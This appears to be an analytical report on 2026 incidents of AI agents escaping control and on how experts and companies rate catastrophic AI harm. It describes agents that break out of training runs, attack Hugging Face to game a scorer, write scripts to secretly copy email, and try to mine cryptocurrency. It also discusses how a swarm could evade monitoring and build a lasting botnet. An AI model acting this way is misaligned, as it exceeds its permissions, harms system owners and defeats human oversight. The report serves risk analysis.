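- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which real systems installed.

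Anadolu Agency reported that the Mythos 5 package ran on 15 systems. An agent no more skilled could reach millions of systems by tampering with software as widely used as CrowdStrike's.

Agents have also tried to obtain money without authorisation. Researchers working with ROME, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted in December 2025 that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that succeeded could in principle use the proceeds to rent computers, a step in METR's rogue-replication scenario.

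On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the agent still required people. At the combined pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, two hours would be enough for more than 300 actions.

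OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, so they did no damage. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from a safety measure, which trained the model to resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads). If the scripts had run, the damage would have depended on whose email the agent could read.

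The full number of such incidents is uncertain. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. One claim is that agents accessed a foreign government's health databases, which could do lasting harm if the records leaked. An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

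Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two of the incidents, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened. An incident that looks harmless today may therefore turn out to have been worse than it seemed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Axios reported in September on tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm. The totals probably differ so much because they are based on different definitions of an incident, and neither measures how much harm the worst incident did.

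### Flaws in software that runs most websites

An agent's possible reach depends on which flaws it can find. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI described the flaws as among the most serious security problems in recent memory and said that AI had found them before attackers did.

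Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the first known attacks to 30 October, nine days after PHP released the fixes. Some of those attackers installed destructive tools. At the time, 73% of PHP installations were unsupported versions. If the same share applies to websites that use PHP, about half of all websites were running unsupported versions.

On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed another 18 flaws, seven of them critical. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the critical ones with the help of AI. These flaws are less alarming than October's because an attacker can exploit them only on systems with unusual settings.

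Attackers also couldn't use one method to exploit the October flaws everywhere, because they had to know the exact version of PHP on each server. AI exposed an underlying problem that PHP's developers had known about for two years without recognising how serious it was. Their team has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found the PHP flaws, had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face three months earlier. The agents in that attack used several previously unknown flaws in the package service. If they had found the PHP flaws instead, they could have tried them on tens of millions of servers before any fix existed. This shows how far an attack might reach, but the July agents may not have been able to carry it out, because finding the PHP flaws may have taken guidance and computing power that an escaped agent wouldn't have.

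### Why the damage stayed small

People made fewer of the important decisions in the later incidents. The spies chose Claude's targets, while OpenAI's agents chose to attack a company even though their task didn't require it. The agents also got into more systems, but the known damage did not grow to match.

One interpretation of these incidents is that the worst these systems can do is less than many people fear. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy of the Hugging Face attack were new, and that familiar defences, such as isolating risky code and giving each account as little access as possible, still work. Hundreds of agents worked for days and still didn't find a general way to fool the scorer. Hugging Face, which is far smaller than the largest technology firms, shut the agents out within days. Breaking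 into computers does limited harm unless those computers control something valuable or dangerous.

The other explanation is that safeguards and luck kept the harm far below what was possible. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so a public model might have been stopped earlier. The role of luck is clearer, because the agents were pursuing a test score, their coordinators stopped running at a fortunate moment, and the systems they reached didn't control money or machinery. Russell warns that similar incidents could easily happen in financial markets, where Knight Capital's much simpler software lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

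Luck is less likely to prevent harm when tens of thousands of agents are running, because even a rare safeguard failure will probably happen in at least one of them. OpenAI's agents also shared what had worked, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence for either explanation. At 11.3 incidents a day, 30 days produce 339. If none of them was a disaster, and if they were independent and equally risky, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 113 such incidents becomes one, which could still mean a disaster nearly every ten days. After a full year without a disaster, we could be equally confident that the rate was below about three a year.

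The low damage in these incidents should not be treated as a maximum, mainly because the agents weren't trying to cause damage. A malicious person could give the same agents a destructive aim, and the PocketOS case shows how little effort destruction can take once a system has access. The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents can gain administrator-level access to a real company's systems, which tests on simulated networks could not show. But the agents gained that access over a weekend, so the attack is weaker evidence of how they would do against a security team that was watching closely. The explanation based on safeguards and luck therefore fits the evidence on cyberattacks better. The incidents provide almost no evidence about harms such as mass deaths, because none of the agents had an obvious way to cause them.

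Investigators could learn more by asking what would have happened if the agents had had a different aim. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Hugging Face and OpenAI could also build a sealed copy of the affected systems, give testers the access that the agents had on 12 July, and measure how much the testers could destroy before anyone stopped them.

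## Expert ratings, company thresholds and forecasts of damage

There is no record of AI catastrophes, so estimates of the largest harms rely heavily on the judgement of people who build or study AI systems.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, held in three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then change their ratings. This helps remove disagreements that come from misreading a question, and makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

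The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and rated the severity of those they knew about professionally. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks.

MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which covers ten types of harm. The table gives two of them.

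| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

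Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | With practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
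| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The top two overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and systems that pursue goals of their own.

These chances shouldn't be added together. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if the catastrophes all happened together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

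### What the ratings can support

An expert who gives the catastrophic level (level 5) any points must think AI could cause that much harm by 2030, so the survey is some evidence that many experts believe the worst achievable harm will soon exceed a million deaths or $100 billion. It can't show how much worse they think the harm could get, because level 5 covers both a $100 billion computer failure and human extinction.

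The results also depend on where the levels start. Level 5 treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally bad, which values each death at $100,000. Wheatley and colleagues used $6 million per death for nuclear accidents, and at that rate a million deaths would equal a $6 trillion loss. The experts were told to rate by the most severe type of harm, so a financial loss alone was enough for level 5. A $50 billion loss has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion.

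Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer 100 million deaths than one million. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also describe the percentages as a summary of expert beliefs that nobody has checked against how often such events happen.

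Forecasting tournaments give much lower chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But one of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths. If harm has a heavy tail, the chance would fall from 21.5% at one million deaths to 0.35% at 800 million with an exponent α of about 0.6, or to 0.01% with an α of about 1.15. Neither value is unusual, since the exponent for stolen personal data was 0.7. The two sets of estimates may therefore disagree less than they seem to, although the survey's figure also includes disasters that kill nobody.

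Some estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are harder to reconcile. Forecasters in one tournament put it at about 3% this century. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 puts it above 10% within the next decade.

The confidence intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty from asking these experts rather than others. They don't account for mistakes the whole field might share. The experts' judgments aren't independent, because they have read the same papers and watched the same models, and none of them has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes correctly. Their rankings may be more reliable than their percentages, though they were divided even on rankings. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons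 and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

### The levels that companies use

AI companies also have to judge how dangerous their models could be, because they use the answer to decide which safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

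On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that can cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

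Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI that does AI research, and for misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It has also published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, a safety case being a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it isn't good enough at stealth or doesn't know enough about its own situation.

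*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the safety case never defines severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described it as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, and has written that society should decide what qualifies. The six reviewers replied that without an agreed definition, DeepMind had to state what size of harm it meant. They chose their own definition for the review.

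The three definitions that give numbers for both people and money imply very different exchange rates between them.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | About $100,000 |
| "Severe" in the DeepMind review | 100 to 1,000 deaths | Over $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
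| "Severe" at OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

An attack that kills 5,000 people and costs $5 billion would count as severe by OpenAI's thresholds because of the deaths, though the cost is far below OpenAI's financial threshold. A computer failure that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would count as severe in the DeepMind review but not by OpenAI's thresholds.

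The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading loss. In each case, a single faulty change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' own minimum for severe harm.

### Whether the steps in risk are real

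A scheme with levels treats risk as if it rose in steps, as a speed limit does. A car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but the police need a set limit to enforce.

Some of the companies' thresholds may be close to a real, sharp change in what AI makes possible. CB-1 concerns whether a person with little training could complete a whole weapons project, and in the chain model, the chance of completing a long project can rise quickly once the hardest steps become possible. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on AISI's Zero Energy test, while GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record, which is also evidence of a sharp change near OpenAI's Critical threshold.

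But that was one simulated network, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is far broader. In August, OpenAI thought only that Astra might be Critical. It applied the label after gathering more evidence, so the date of the designation reflects when OpenAI became confident, which may be later than when the danger arose. OpenAI can also change the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began to rewrite the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

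To show that the worst achievable harm jumps at a line, a company would have to estimate that harm for several models on each side of it, with the same access and defences. If the estimates doubled from each model to the next but rose fiftyfold at the line, the jump would be real. Without such estimates, it's safer to treat the levels as rules for making decisions.

Company thresholds can also make a model less dangerous as its capability rises. A model that crosses a threshold gets stronger safeguards and fewer people can use its full abilities, so the public version of a Critical model could be less dangerous than an unrestricted model just below the threshold. This drop in danger disappears if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards.

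OpenAI has since put more weight on access and defences. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. Models in training get no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out of the sealed systems. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This approach is closer to judging H(capability, access, defences) than a threshold based on capability alone, but OpenAI still decides for itself whether the protections are enough.

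### Severity without probability

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't only due to impossible standards.

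Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a severity and a probability. A hypothetical tolerance would be at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model causes more than $10 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size but no probability, so it doesn't show how much risk the company accepts. Risk reports can also lack numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models go off the rails from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose.

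Most of the companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Several measured their risk against what competitors' models already make possible. Each company can then loosen its standards a little because the others have, which is again the problem with marginal harm.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how careful they are in practice, so a company that ignored its own detailed document could still score well. The companies have also changed their rules since then. The main complaint still applies to the DeepMind safety case, though the two reviews aren't entirely independent because SaferAI took part in both.

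### A forecast for 2027

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under one controller. That much damage would qualify as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and would be at least 20 times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

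Amodei's reasoning starts with the July attack on Hugging Face. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but thinks a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks AI has improved drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors.

The essay doesn't explain the step from there to the whole internet in a year. If time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, they will grow about 2.7-fold in six months and 7-fold in twelve. Hugging Face's claim for $100 million is probably the highest figure for the July damage, and $200 billion is 2,000 times as much. For a 7-fold rise in capability to produce a 2,000-fold rise in damage, damage would have to grow roughly as the fourth power of the time horizon. This is possible, because July's damage was well below what those agents could have done,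 and because one flaw in common software can expose millions of machines. But a steady trend in capability doesn't establish that damage will jump this much.

The forecast also attributes the low damage in July to the agents' limited ability. But those agents were only looking for information about a scorer, and more capable agents with the same aim might just get it faster. Agents would build a lasting botnet only if they had some use for millions of computers or a person told them to build it.

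### What security experts objected to

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports reactions from the security industry. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality.

One objection is that the internet is varied. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that data passes through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems, with no central switch. This is a strong objection to the words "entire internet" but a much weaker one to the damage figure, because many organisations share the same software. The CrowdStrike outage affected only Windows computers that ran one company's product, but it still cost billions. Moshe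 Vardi of Rice University similarly told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet.

Computing power is another obstacle. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while a swarm of agents needs models and chips. Air and colleagues put the price of a chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so a million agents with a chip each would cost $24 million to $48 million a day. John Thickstun of Cornell University says that advanced chips are scarce and that AI would need human help to get many more of them.

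However, the cost limits the number of agents more than the number of hijacked computers. Most machines in a botnet could run ordinary malicious software, which needs no AI model. If 2,000 agents wrote that software and chose the targets, their chips would cost $48,000 to $96,000 a day, which a successful criminal group could afford. The agents might not pay at all. In July they ran on OpenAI's computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that whoever pays for the computing may not know the agents are there.

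Lee also argued that companies can monitor commercial models and cut off anyone who misuses them. In July, OpenAI took 12 days to do this to its own agents, though it has since extended its monitoring to all internal use of models with tools. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Attackers can avoid company monitoring by using models that anyone can download, and Anthropic has already seen some attackers switch after its safeguards blocked them. The UK's NCSC expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, so monitoring may offer less protection within Amodei's forecast period or soon after it.

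Sabin notes that the July agents were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers, which detect and block harmful activity, switched off. Misra told Hürriyet Daily News that no security engineer would have let such a poorly sealed system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence. More care by developers would make a repeat less likely, but it wouldn't reduce what a swarm could do without safeguards, and developers will probably keep testing models with safeguards off.

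Some experts thought a smaller version of the danger already existed. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. The company Calif has used AI to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Billions of dollars in damage is a fairly low threshold, since people caused that much with the NotPetya attack in 2017 without AI agents.

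Several people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Madduluri's company sells protection against online attacks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive published his warning. These interests are a reason to look for missing steps in their arguments, but they don't make either claim false.

### What would confirm or refute it

The forecast period runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. Amodei wrote that a swarm could be capable of a takeover, so the absence of one wouldn't refute him. The forecast also depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that AI has no fixed chance of disaster and that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. If developers slow down and no takeover happens, he could reasonably say that the warning worked.

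A large outage alone wouldn't prove him right either. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes how failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November 2026 led to speculation about superintelligence. The US homeland security secretary encouraged the speculation by repeating a contact's theory on television. Investigations pointed instead to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

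A botnet would strongly confirm the forecast if investigators traced it to AI agents, it spread across many unrelated kinds of system, and it survived for weeks while defenders tried to remove it. To match the whole forecast, it would also have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A botnet that did $20 billion of damage through one popular program would support Madduluri's view more than Amodei's.

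Researchers could also test the claim without waiting for an attack. They could build a sealed network with dozens of different operating systems and router types, and staff it with defenders. They would then give the best models of September 2027 a limited computing budget and tell them to take over as much of the network as they could. If the models took most of it and kept it for several weeks, the capability part of the forecast would look right. If they kept losing machines faster than they gained them, even with their safeguards off and a person helping them, that part of the forecast would look wrong for the models of that year.
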